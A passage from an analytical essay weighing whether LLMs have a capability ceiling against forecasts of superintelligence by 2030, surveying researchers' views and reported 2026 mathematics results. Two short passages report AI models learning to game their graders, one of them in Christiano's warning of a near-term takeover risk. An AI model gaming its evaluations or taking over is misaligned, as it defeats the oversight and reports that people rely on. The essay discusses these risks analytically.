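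The third premise is easier to attack. The ceiling claim covers only half of it, because LLMs could fall short of superintelligence and still automate the research that produces it. For someone who expects this, LLM trends are still indirect evidence about the date of superintelligence, because they help predict when LLMs will be able to do that research. The undercutting argument therefore fully applies only to people who think the ceiling is too low for LLMs to automate the research, or that any successor LLMs find would come too late.

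The argument also doesn't support a late date. Byrnes complains that a lot of people seem to think either that LLMs will scale to AGI within a couple of years or that AGI is "stupid hype". But AGI may be reachable by another route even if LLMs can't get there. Without the LLM trends, a person is left with whatever date they would have believed on other grounds.

One such ground is the human brain. Byrnes points out that some algorithm can found companies and invent new sciences, because people's brains run one, and he thinks its core is fairly simple. This is a reason to expect that someone will eventually find a better paradigm and that progress will then be rapid. It is a much weaker reason to expect the discovery before 2030, since the brain was equally good evidence in 1990 that such an algorithm exists.

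Private knowledge is another possible ground. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs Safe Superintelligence, has ideas about how to make AI learn as efficiently as people do, but The Decoder (2025) reports his view that such ideas can no longer be discussed freely. He might therefore have good reasons for his date that nobody outside his company can assess. Without knowing those reasons, other people can justifiably share his confidence only as far as they trust his record, which is strong.

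The most important reply to the undercutting argument is that the success of LLMs has brought AI far more money, chips and researchers than it had ten years ago, all of which can help to find and build a successor even if LLMs are a dead end. Sutskever made a similar point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said AI is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

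His own company, SSI, is an example. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it has raised $7 billion. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI and that access to its new chips would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold. Sutskever says that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" (quoted in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*). It's hard to imagine a company with no product raising so much for unproven ideas before ChatGPT.

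The big LLM companies might also change direction themselves. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue from July 2025, one participant took OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a sign that the leading laboratories aren't too locked into one paradigm to innovate when a method runs into diminishing returns. That is reasonable, but o1 changed how developers train and run an LLM, and replacing the LLM would be harder. The same participant admits that their median date for superintelligence is decades away after talking to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to others. Such a large shift suggests that nobody should hold a number like 70% very firmly.

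How much the reply helps depends on what the next paradigm needs. Byrnes expects that training a human-level AI from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card. If he is right, a shortage of chips isn't holding the new paradigm back, and a thousand times more of them won't bring it much closer. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that early versions of any new paradigm will be much less efficient than later ones, so it will first become useful on a very large computing cluster, perhaps in combination with LLMs. If so, the data centres that companies have built for LLMs would bring the date forward. The commenter's account seems closer to how AI has usually developed.

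Even so, someone who would otherwise give a new paradigm a 3% chance each year needs 24% a year to support the 70% forecast, so the boom would have to multiply the yearly chance by eight. Spending on AI has grown by more than that, but discoveries seldom rise in proportion to spending, and much of the money goes to making LLMs bigger and serving them to customers. A new paradigm would also have to compete with LLMs. Byrnes expects it to struggle for attention and revenue until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can do more every month. The inherited resources are a good reason to raise a 3% chance to 5% or perhaps 10%, but raising it to 24% takes a further reason, such as a promising candidate that already works or LLMs that can do the research themselves.

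### Researchers who think language models will fall short

Byrnes believes in a ceiling more firmly than anyone else discussed here. In June 2025 he wrote that LLMs won't scale to superintelligence with any kind of further training or supporting software, "not soon, not ever". He said he could be wrong and that people should plan for that possibility. In July 2026, in the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he repeated that people have a way of figuring things out that LLMs will never have, but said this was tricky to turn into predictions. He is confident that LLMs couldn't wipe out humanity and then go on to invent centuries of new technology and colonise the galaxy. He only leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity at all.

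He is much less sure about the date. In June 2025 he estimated that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between mid-2030 and mid-2050. He didn't think anyone could strongly rule out superintelligence by 2030, because LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and developing a new paradigm might not require people to first build huge data centres or train a generation of experts. But he was sceptical that researchers would get there in under five years, because they didn't seem far enough along.

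Byrnes gives no probability for 2030, but his words allow a rough estimate. If "probably" means 80%, and he divides the rest evenly between earlier and later dates, superintelligence before mid-2030 gets about 10%. Nearly all of that has to come from a new paradigm, since he gives LLMs almost no chance. These probabilities are easily consistent. The undercutting argument also has little force against him, because he uses the history of LLMs only as an example of how fast a field can move and doesn't extrapolate from it. He holds the ceiling claim in full and the near-term claim only in its weakest form, that it might happen.

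Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, took a similar position in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He expected that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI, and that LLMs would still be only useful tools in the 2030s. He also expected someone to find a different approach, "probably in 2030s, possibly tomorrow (but likely not tomorrow)". He guessed that people had roughly 5 to 15 years, until sometime between 2030 and 2040. A comment in the discussion that followed also treated the ceiling as uncertain, giving a 20% chance that someone will rig LLMs up into something that takes off.

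Ruthenis's claim is narrower than Byrnes's. He allowed that the different approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture", and a slightly altered LLM would normally still be an LLM. By the definitions used here, he doubts today's methods but doesn't commit himself to a permanent ceiling on LLM-based systems. He also said that if LLMs solved mathematics, which he didn't expect, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. By July 2026 Byrnes was discussing LLM-generated results on the well-known unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. That condition has at least begun to be met, so Ruthenis's 2025 forecast is a poor guide to what he ought to believe now.

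Sutskever's statements don't clearly commit him to either claim, though he can seem to hold both. He told Patel in November 2025 that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". Asked when there would be a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, he said "like 5 to 20" years, without giving probabilities. That range runs from November 2030 to 2045, so only its first few weeks fall within the near-term period.

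Two days after its original article on the interview, The Decoder added that Sutskever had clarified on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He had described this missing ability to Patel as reliable generalisation, and he believes nobody knows how to build it. His view is close to Byrnes's idea of a permanent weakness. The large difference is that Sutskever was talking about current methods, and he suggested possible remedies, such as a different pretraining recipe or better ways to judge a half-finished solution, that might leave an LLM at the centre of the system.

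In August 2026 Globes published an unconfirmed report that SSI might be about to unveil a language model. If the report was right, Sutskever may hope to add his missing ingredient to language models. In that case, his forecast belongs under P(L) in the equation, and he doesn't believe in a ceiling on LLM-based systems. A single word in a headline is weak evidence, but nothing he told Patel rules this reading out.

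Patel is in a similar position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that companies outside software haven't adopted AI more widely because the models lack abilities those companies need, and he rejects the usual explanation that new technology spreads slowly. Yet he expects actual AGI "in the next decade or two", which puts most of his probability after 2030. He pictures AGI as billions of human-like intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn.

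Patel worries most about LLMs' lack of continual learning, and the dispute about it shows how a forecast can move from one part of the equation to another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that Patel thought this bottleneck would last more than a few years, and that Sutskever agreed it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. All four could accept that the models lacked the ability at the time. If developers give it to an LLM, someone with Patel's worries should expect LLMs to get much further, and their forecast depends less on a new paradigm. If only a different kind of AI can have it, the same worries support a ceiling on LLMs.

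Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind often says that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and in January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. These views don't commit him to either claim. He hasn't accepted a ceiling on LLMs, since he also said in December 2025 that scaling up current systems would at the very least provide a key component of AGI and might provide all of it. His dates are for AGI, so they aren't a forecast of superintelligence.

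François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, is another critic whose target is easy to misread. For years he argued that making pretrained models bigger wouldn't produce general intelligence. In 2025 he cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems while running. Many of those models were based on LLMs, so he shortened his timeline partly because of progress in LLMs, which would make little sense if he thought LLMs could never reach AGI.

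Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes much closer to the ceiling claim, and has called LLMs a dead end on the way to human-level AI. But in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could easily take much longer. Even if he is right about LLMs, none of this supports a date of 2030.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to where LLMs get their knowledge. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that search and learning win in the long run because they are general methods that can use growing amounts of computation. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), Sutton disagrees with the many readers who took the essay as an argument for scaling up LLMs. In his view, LLMs have scaled up learning, but they learn from human text, which is finite and second-hand, and they are weak at creating new data by interacting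 with the world. On that reading, an LLM may be the largest attempt yet to build human knowledge into a machine, which is the approach his essay warned against. This objection is about what kind of AI will win and doesn't imply a date, since an agent that learns everything from its own experience could arrive in three years or in thirty.

None of these researchers combines a firm ceiling on LLM-based systems with confidence in superintelligence by 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares don't either, since they leave open whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. Byrnes, Ruthenis and Sutskever all chose ranges beginning at five years, which is 2030 when counted from 2025. The match means little, because people use five years as a round number for "not very soon", and anyone who repeats the same range in December 2026 would move its start to the end of 2031.

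### Short forecasts and the surveys

Most people who are confident that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years expect LLMs either to become superintelligent or to automate the research that leads to it. Kokotajlo is a clear example. In a conversation summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a more than 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, put the chance at around 20%. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

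Both men thought the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and for many practical purposes they may be right. But it matters a great deal to someone who believes in a ceiling. If this person gives LLMs a 5% chance of producing an explosion before 2029, matching Erdil's 20% requires about a 16% chance that a new paradigm does it by then. Matching even 50% requires about 47%, with only two years to go. Erdil's forecast also shows how widely one person's expectations can be spread over time, since he gives a 20% chance to an explosion within about two years, while his median date for full automation is 2040.

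Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a warning in November 2026 that also concerns LLMs. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Developers already train LLMs this way, so his warning doesn't obviously depend on a new paradigm. He didn't give a probability in that sentence, and a takeover isn't the same event as the arrival of superintelligence, since an AI might take over without outperforming large organisations at nearly everything, and a superintelligence might never attempt a takeover. Someone who believes LLMs have a low ceiling would need a separate argument to share his urgency.

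The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which published its answers in June 2026, gave much later dates. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047, and the median expert expected it in 2050. AGI as the panel defined it is a lower milestone than superintelligence, yet the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance by 2030 therefore disagrees sharply with them.

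The two milestones don't match exactly, because the panel counted only commercially available systems, which excludes a superintelligence that a company kept for its own use. Some of the experts might think superintelligence a little more likely than their answers suggest, but hardly by enough to close a gap this large.

Someone who believes in the ceiling also can't simply adopt the panel's 20% probability by 2039. The experts were forecasting AI of any kind, so some of that probability must come from scenarios in which LLMs reach the milestone. If those scenarios account for three quarters of it, 5 percentage points remain for all other kinds of AI.

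## Why language models might never be enough, and the replies

Byrnes gives LLMs almost no chance of ever becoming superintelligent, and anyone who agrees needs an argument strong enough to justify that confidence. Critics make four main arguments: LLMs copy people, they stop learning when their training ends, they take their concepts from human writing, and mathematicians can prove that they will always make mistakes. Someone who also expects superintelligence by 2030 needs an argument that applies to everything developers could build on an LLM but exempts at least one other kind of AI.

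### Copying people

The argument from imitation runs as follows:

1. An LLM gets nearly all its abilities by imitating text that people wrote.
2. Imitation can teach a system only what people already know, or what it can piece together from that.
3. Reinforcement learning adds too little to change this.
4. So LLMs will stop near the edge of human knowledge.

Byrnes defended the claims about imitation and reinforcement learning in July 2026, though his conclusion was milder. He said reinforcement learning matters a great deal but imitation explains far more of what LLMs can do, comparing the first to an elephant and the second to Mount Everest.

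His main reason is that reinforcement learning supplies much less information per token than training on next-token prediction. Suppose a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half. Its penalty is then 1 bit per token (using logarithms to base 2), so a text of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 bits of correction. In reinforcement learning, the same model might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get back only a pass or fail. If it passes half the time, that result carries 1 bit. If it passes one time in a hundred, the result is nearly always a fail and carries about 0.08 bits on average.

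Reinforcement learning therefore supplies at most 0.01% as much information per token as pretraining. Byrnes suggests the same figure for a model whose developers spend half their training compute on reinforcement learning. The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because much of the surprise in a text is noise, such as the choice between two synonyms. But even if only one bit in a hundred were useful, a text would still supply a hundred times as much useful information as a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length.

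Byrnes has other evidence too. Models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, even though their rewards generally don't depend on readability, so reinforcement learning can't have remade them completely. AI companies also still pay for expert writing for models to imitate. And Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model trained by reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training usually could too, given up to about a thousand tries. Byrnes warns against relying on this result because it comes from openly available models that are now old.

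*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported the opposite, finding that after reinforcement learning a model could solve some tasks it had never solved before. Byrnes isn't persuaded. To follow his explanation, suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the 10% to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes would say that it already knew all the steps and has only become better at choosing them. That may be true, but a mathematician who knew all the steps and chose correctly 95% of the time would be very good at mathematics.

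The weak premise is that reinforcement learning adds too little. Bits measure how much information goes in, but some bits matter far more than others. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a model gains nothing important from knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for, while a complete reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of Python. Another reader asked why companies would spend a fifth of their training compute on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that it targets the abilities companies care about. He also changed a heading in his post to refer to information content instead of contributions to LLMs' capabilities, which is a real concession because the ceiling is a claim about capabilities.

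Developers can also get around the one-bit limit. They can give a model hints until it solves a problem, delete the hints, and train the model to imitate the solution, which again provides a training signal at every token. DeepMind's AlphaZero did something similar with board games. It searched ahead for better moves than its network would have chosen, trained the network on the results, and repeated this until it was far better than any person. Genewein and colleagues think LLMs may be able to improve similarly, by using extra computation to find better answers and then learning from them. A model probably learns less per token from its own solutions than from an expert's, because its own are less surprising to it, but it can produce as many as its developers have the computing power to generate.

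The argument still has some force in subjects where there is little human work to imitate and no program can check the answers. Byrnes also doubts that checking answers is enough without human work to imitate. He knows of no demonstration that an LLM can master a subject far from anything people have thought about, even when a program can check every answer.

### Learning that stops when training ends

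People keep learning on the job for decades, but a released LLM doesn't. Many developers treat this as a memory problem and try to solve it with longer contexts or better notes. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that they misunderstand what learning does. In Byrnes's view, no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years acquiring new ways to think.

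He takes literally Amodei's phrase about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines sealing the data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. LLMs, he thinks, would not. His case against them has five steps:

1. To build a new field, a mind has to learn concepts that rest on other new concepts, one after another.
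2. While people use an LLM, its weights stay fixed, so it has to make sense of any new concept from its context, and do so again for every token it writes.
3. The network can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token.
4. A tall enough stack of new concepts takes more steps than that.
5. So an LLM can't build a new field while people are using it.

Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Linear algebra consists of connected ideas (matrices, rank, determinants, eigenvectors), and nearly every sentence in a textbook links one unfamiliar idea to another. A human student would also find these sentences baffling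 on the first day, but after some weeks her brain has changed and they make sense. The LLM's weights don't change when the textbooks are put into its context, so it can't make the same progress.

The limit comes from the network's fixed number of layers, which it runs through once for each token in a forward pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out one new concept from text. It could then work out a chain of ten new concepts in one pass, each building on the last. If eigenvectors depend on matrix multiplication, which depends on matrices, and so on for 15 levels, the network runs out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors.

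Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and his readers objected to his reasoning on several grounds. The most obvious reply is that written reasoning supplies the missing steps, since 1,000 tokens let a 100-layer network take up to 100,000 sequential steps. The model might use the early steps to work out what a matrix is and write down an explanation, which later passes could read and build on.

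Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text. On the next pass, the network has to understand both the textbook and its own notes from scratch, in the same 100 layers. He adds that it would do no better with the private notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices. Little information carries over between passes, too. Inside the network, thousands of numbers represent each token, but only the chosen token is fed back in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token can carry about 17 bits.

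Byrnes and his main opponent in the discussion came to agree that Byrnes is right about linear algebra if no possible text could explain eigenvectors to this network within one pass. But the opponent thinks such a text may well exist for some model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, perhaps using analogies that would mean nothing to a person. It could also teach the model to write several explanations of each idea and to look for another when one doesn't help. This process would be messy and slow, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

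A more technical reply is that a growing cache could substitute for changing weights. An LLM stores intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache and draws on them when processing each new token. It makes little difference to that processing whether useful information is in the weights or in the cache. But the stored results are arranged by layer. A new token's fifth layer can use only what the first few layers computed from the earlier text, so the deepest insights reach only the deepest layers. The model can get around this by restating an insight in words its early layers can interpret, which leads back to the question of whether such words exist.

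One reader who found Byrnes convincing asked what would happen if the first layer could look back at the last layer's results for the previous token. Information could then flow from deep layers to shallow ones without passing through a single token, which carries only about 17 bits. The fixed weights would only need to contain a rule for learning, and the understanding would happen in the activations. This would be a modest change, and the result would still be an LLM by the definitions used here. That is a problem for the view that the limit on steps will always hold for all LLM-based systems.

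In the third reply, a reader accepts most of Byrnes's argument but denies that it matters much. AI research may not need concepts as new as linear algebra once was. Statistics, deep learning and the engineering of fast programs already have well-developed concepts, which LLMs learn in pretraining, and combining them well may be enough to produce plenty of improvements. If so, LLMs could fall short of a real country of geniuses and still automate AI research. The reader wasn't sure that Byrnes would disagree. This reply is the most important for whether both claims can be held, because it would mean that the ceiling on LLMs is above the level needed to automate AI research.

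All these replies are about a model with fixed weights, but developers can also change the weights. In February 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a quick way to do this, called Doc-to-LoRA. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a model's large tables of weights fixed and adds to each one the product of two much thinner tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a typical small LoRA for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers normally find those numbers by training. Sakana trained a second network to produce them directly from a document, so the model can absorb the document without further training.

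Byrnes said the idea was cool but wasn't "real" continual learning, by which he means learning that can keep building on itself, as AlphaZero's did over millions of games. Absorbing one document falls far short of that. A reader suggested that the added tables could be much bigger, perhaps as big as the model itself, which would leave room for much more learning.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that a model that trains on its own conclusions will sometimes be wrong, treat the error as knowledge, make further errors because of it, and get worse in the long run. A program that checks proofs can prevent this in mathematics, but people developed mathematics for thousands of years without one. In reply, a reader suggested that LLM agents could test their conclusions as scientists do, through experiments and human review, and then train only on those that survived. Byrnes allows that something like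 this might work a little, but nobody has shown that it can keep working for years.

The technical obstacles to changing weights have shrunk. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the problem, describes the old fear of catastrophic interference, in which a network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and pretraining helps further. Developers now routinely put one model through several very different stages of training, which they couldn't do if interference were still severe. According to the essay, LLMs remain weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and LLMs don't reliably do the same. But the essay also suggests that a system might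 reach new insights without being good at this.

Of the four arguments, this one fits the two claims best. It concerns something LLMs lack during use, and it doesn't apply to an AI that keeps changing its weights as it learns. Byrnes has made a good case that a model with fixed weights can't use its context alone to develop many new ideas that build on one another. He has given much less support for the claim that no method of updating an LLM's weights will ever fix this, and the ceiling depends on that claim. The March post doesn't prove that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence, and Byrnes warned readers not to take it as proof.

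### Borrowed concepts

Genewein and colleagues list an "abstraction barrier" among the things that might slow or stop progress beyond AGI. The idea comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors:

1. People form new concepts by finding patterns in raw experience and testing them against the world.
2. LLMs learn mainly from text, in which people have already done this work.
3. A system that has only ever handled finished concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones.
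4. So an LLM can't go beyond human concepts, however fast it thinks and however much it remembers.

Their example is a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, LLMs improve quickly on benchmarks because people wrote the questions and know the answers, and progress may slow once the models reach the limits of what people understand.

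The example is a very demanding test, since no person alive before Newton could have reached general relativity either. That took more than two centuries after his *Principia*, many experiments, and thousands of people building on one another's work. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, such as getting from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to universal gravitation. People have begun deliberately training models on old text, so this could be tested.

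The weakest premise is that handling finished concepts can't produce new ones. Mathematicians often get new concepts from old ones without looking at the world. The idea of a group, for instance, grew largely out of work on solving equations. LLM-based systems also aren't confined to text, since they can run simulations, analyse measurements and order experiments. Genewein and colleagues call the barrier an open question and say the problem has eased somewhat with each generation of models.

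Lerchner's own version is stronger, and it makes the two claims harder to hold together. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, this limit applies to every computer program that lacks experience, including any successor to LLMs. Someone who believes in superintelligence by 2030 would then have to expect that within four years somebody will build an AI that has experiences, which is much harder to defend than expecting a new learning algorithm.

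The milder version does little to support an early date for superintelligence. If an AI must form its concepts from raw data and test them against nature, it has to wait for chemical reactions to run and organisms to grow. Genewein and colleagues think this could tie the growth of intelligence to the pace of laboratory science. They also see a way past the barrier that needs no new concepts, since millions of AGIs working together might amount to a superintelligence even if each were limited to human ones.

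### What the proofs prove

A proof would settle the matter if it were about the right thing. The argument people hope to get from the existing ones goes roughly like this:

1. Every LLM must make some mistakes, and no amount of scale can remove them all.
2. A system that must make mistakes of this kind can't be superintelligent.
3. So no LLM will be superintelligent.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give several proofs of the first premise. The simplest is a version of Cantor's diagonal argument, which starts with an ordered list of all LLMs and another of all possible questions. The correct answer to the first question is then defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question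 wrong. The proof assumes that a computer could produce the list of models, which is reasonable, and that the correct answers can be defined based on the models' answers, which is less realistic.

They strengthen this to infinitely many mistakes per model. The printed proof has a slip. It picks the model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is still guaranteed only one mistake. The result is true, however, and going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes the proof, because this order returns to every model infinitely often.

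Their other results use more familiar facts. No program can solve the halting problem (telling whether any given program will eventually stop), so an LLM that always gives an answer must be wrong infinitely often. A model of limited size can't store unlimited information. Facts with no pattern, like the results of a million coin tosses, can't be worked out from one another, so the number of training examples has to grow at least as fast as the number of facts.

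None of this supports the second premise. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the results on inevitable mistakes don't depend on the architecture or the training method, so they count equally against a new paradigm. They would even apply to a human brain if a computer could simulate one. A superintelligence only has to outperform organisations of people, which can't solve the halting problem either.

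Tools help with only some of these limits. An LLM with a calculator and a search engine is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument still applies to it. But a system that can look things up doesn't have to store every arbitrary fact in its weights, and checking a date doesn't make a historian less competent. It can also decline to answer, which the halting proof doesn't allow.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves something more useful, because his limit differs from task to task. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

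R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where X is the input, Y is the output somebody wants, H(Y) is the uncertainty about that output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is how much of the uncertainty the input removes. Suppose a customer might want any of eight equally likely designs, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty, and her request narrows them to two. The request has removed 2 bits of the 3, so the ceiling is 2/3. No model can do better by this measure, however large it is, because the missing bit isn't in the request.

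A tool can supply the missing information. If the software looks up the customer's last order and finds which design she prefers, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the ceiling and can close the whole gap, except for any part that depends on taste or opinion with no fixed answer. The ceiling is already 1 for formal proofs and fully specified code, so his theorem places no limit on how good LLMs can become at mathematics.

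Majumdar also proves that errors compound. If each step has at least a 0.1% chance of ruining the output, the chance of an acceptable result is at most about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000. People often cite this kind of calculation against LLMs, but it rests on two strong assumptions, that the risk at each step never falls below some minimum and that later text never repairs an earlier error. A reasoning model breaks the second assumption whenever it detects a mistake in its working and starts again, since only the final answer counts. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker that catches errors along the way can slow the decline. He expects this to work for code, where most errors show up near where they occur, and to fail for poetry, where it may not be clear that a line is wrong until the poem is finished.

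### What happened to mathematics in 2026

If these arguments imply a low ceiling in any field, it should show in research mathematics, where the easy problems have been solved and a new result is by definition something nobody knew. But AI systems did extremely well there in 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Alpöge wrote the proof for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and passed several independent checks. Alpöge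 also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Twelve days later Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, five pages long. It settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Every square table of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a direction that the table stretches or shrinks without turning. The question is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, or more exactly, whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

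According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the model made progress worth posting on roughly one problem in eleven. These were research problems, and few mathematicians would expect to solve one in eleven of those they were given.

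In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, to test whether AI had solved only obscure ones that no one had seriously tried. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

The same count answers another common objection, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which sometimes only requires trying enough cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

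These results refute both the claim that LLMs can't produce new knowledge and the imitation argument's conclusion that LLMs will stop near the edge of what people know. Byrnes's milder claim about imitation could still be true, because a system limited to human concepts can still combine them into proofs no human had found. The results also lower the credibility of anyone who was sure in 2024 or 2025 that LLMs would never do this.

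In July 2026 Byrnes argued that LLMs were solving problems within existing frameworks and weren't building new ones. He pointed out that mathematicians could absorb the LLM results of that time quickly, whereas a student of number theory spends years acquiring concepts that would have meant nothing to her at the start. Even a brilliant five-page counterexample to a famous problem looks like work within an existing framework.

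The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify because nobody can absorb it quickly. It might contain a powerful new idea that mathematicians will take years to find, or it might be a huge assembly of known techniques. A proof of 17 million lines must at least rest on many intermediate results, each building on earlier ones. This is some evidence against Byrnes's claim that files and notes can't support many layers of new knowledge.

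But he can answer that once Lean has checked a lemma, a model can use it by reading the statement, without understanding why it is true. The checker partly replaces the understanding a person would rely on. This makes the tower possible in mathematics, but doesn't show that it's possible in biology or politics. The results also don't show how much of the direction came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

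### Tasks that nobody can check cheaply

Mathematics is the best possible case for LLMs because people have written a great deal of it for them to imitate, and a program can check the results. Most valuable work can't be checked this way. A company can't run its ten-year strategy a thousand times to see which version earns the most, and there is no pass-or-fail test for a historian's new interpretation.

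In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think a string of mathematical successes reveals little about how it does on open-ended tasks. Models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November, and their record at AI research is mixed.

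The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while models improve at both. If models go from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 35% on open-ended ones, the gap widens from 20 points to 55. It would be natural for developers to start where training is cheapest and move on later. They can also turn some open-ended work into checkable work, for example by splitting a long report into claims that a program can compare with the report's sources, or by having a second model grade the result.

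That last method has a weakness, because a model trained on a bad grader's scores learns to raise those scores whether or not its work improves. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem, and they regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. To train a system beyond human level at a task, developers need scores that stay accurate beyond that level. Lean provides them for proofs, but nobody knows how to provide them for general intelligence.

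This may be the best evidence for a permanent weakness in LLMs, but it doesn't clearly favour a successor. No AI can quickly find out whether a ten-year strategy works, and a new paradigm that needed as many graded attempts as LLMs do would have the same weakness. People manage because they learn a lot from a few experiences, many of them ambiguous. Someone who believes both claims therefore has to expect that, within four years, a non-LLM AI will learn from scarce and unreliable feedback about as well as people do.

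## How soon a new paradigm could arrive

Nobody has built an AI that learns like that, so there is no trend to extend to 2030. One alternative is to look at how often AI research has produced big advances. Scott Alexander did this on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, in reply to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He thinks that conclusion doesn't follow, even if they are right about LLMs.

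### What a base rate supports

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for a while will probably go on for about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so his median estimate for the next advance as big is about nine years from now. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so his median for an advance of that size is about sixteen years. He gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one like deep learning within five.

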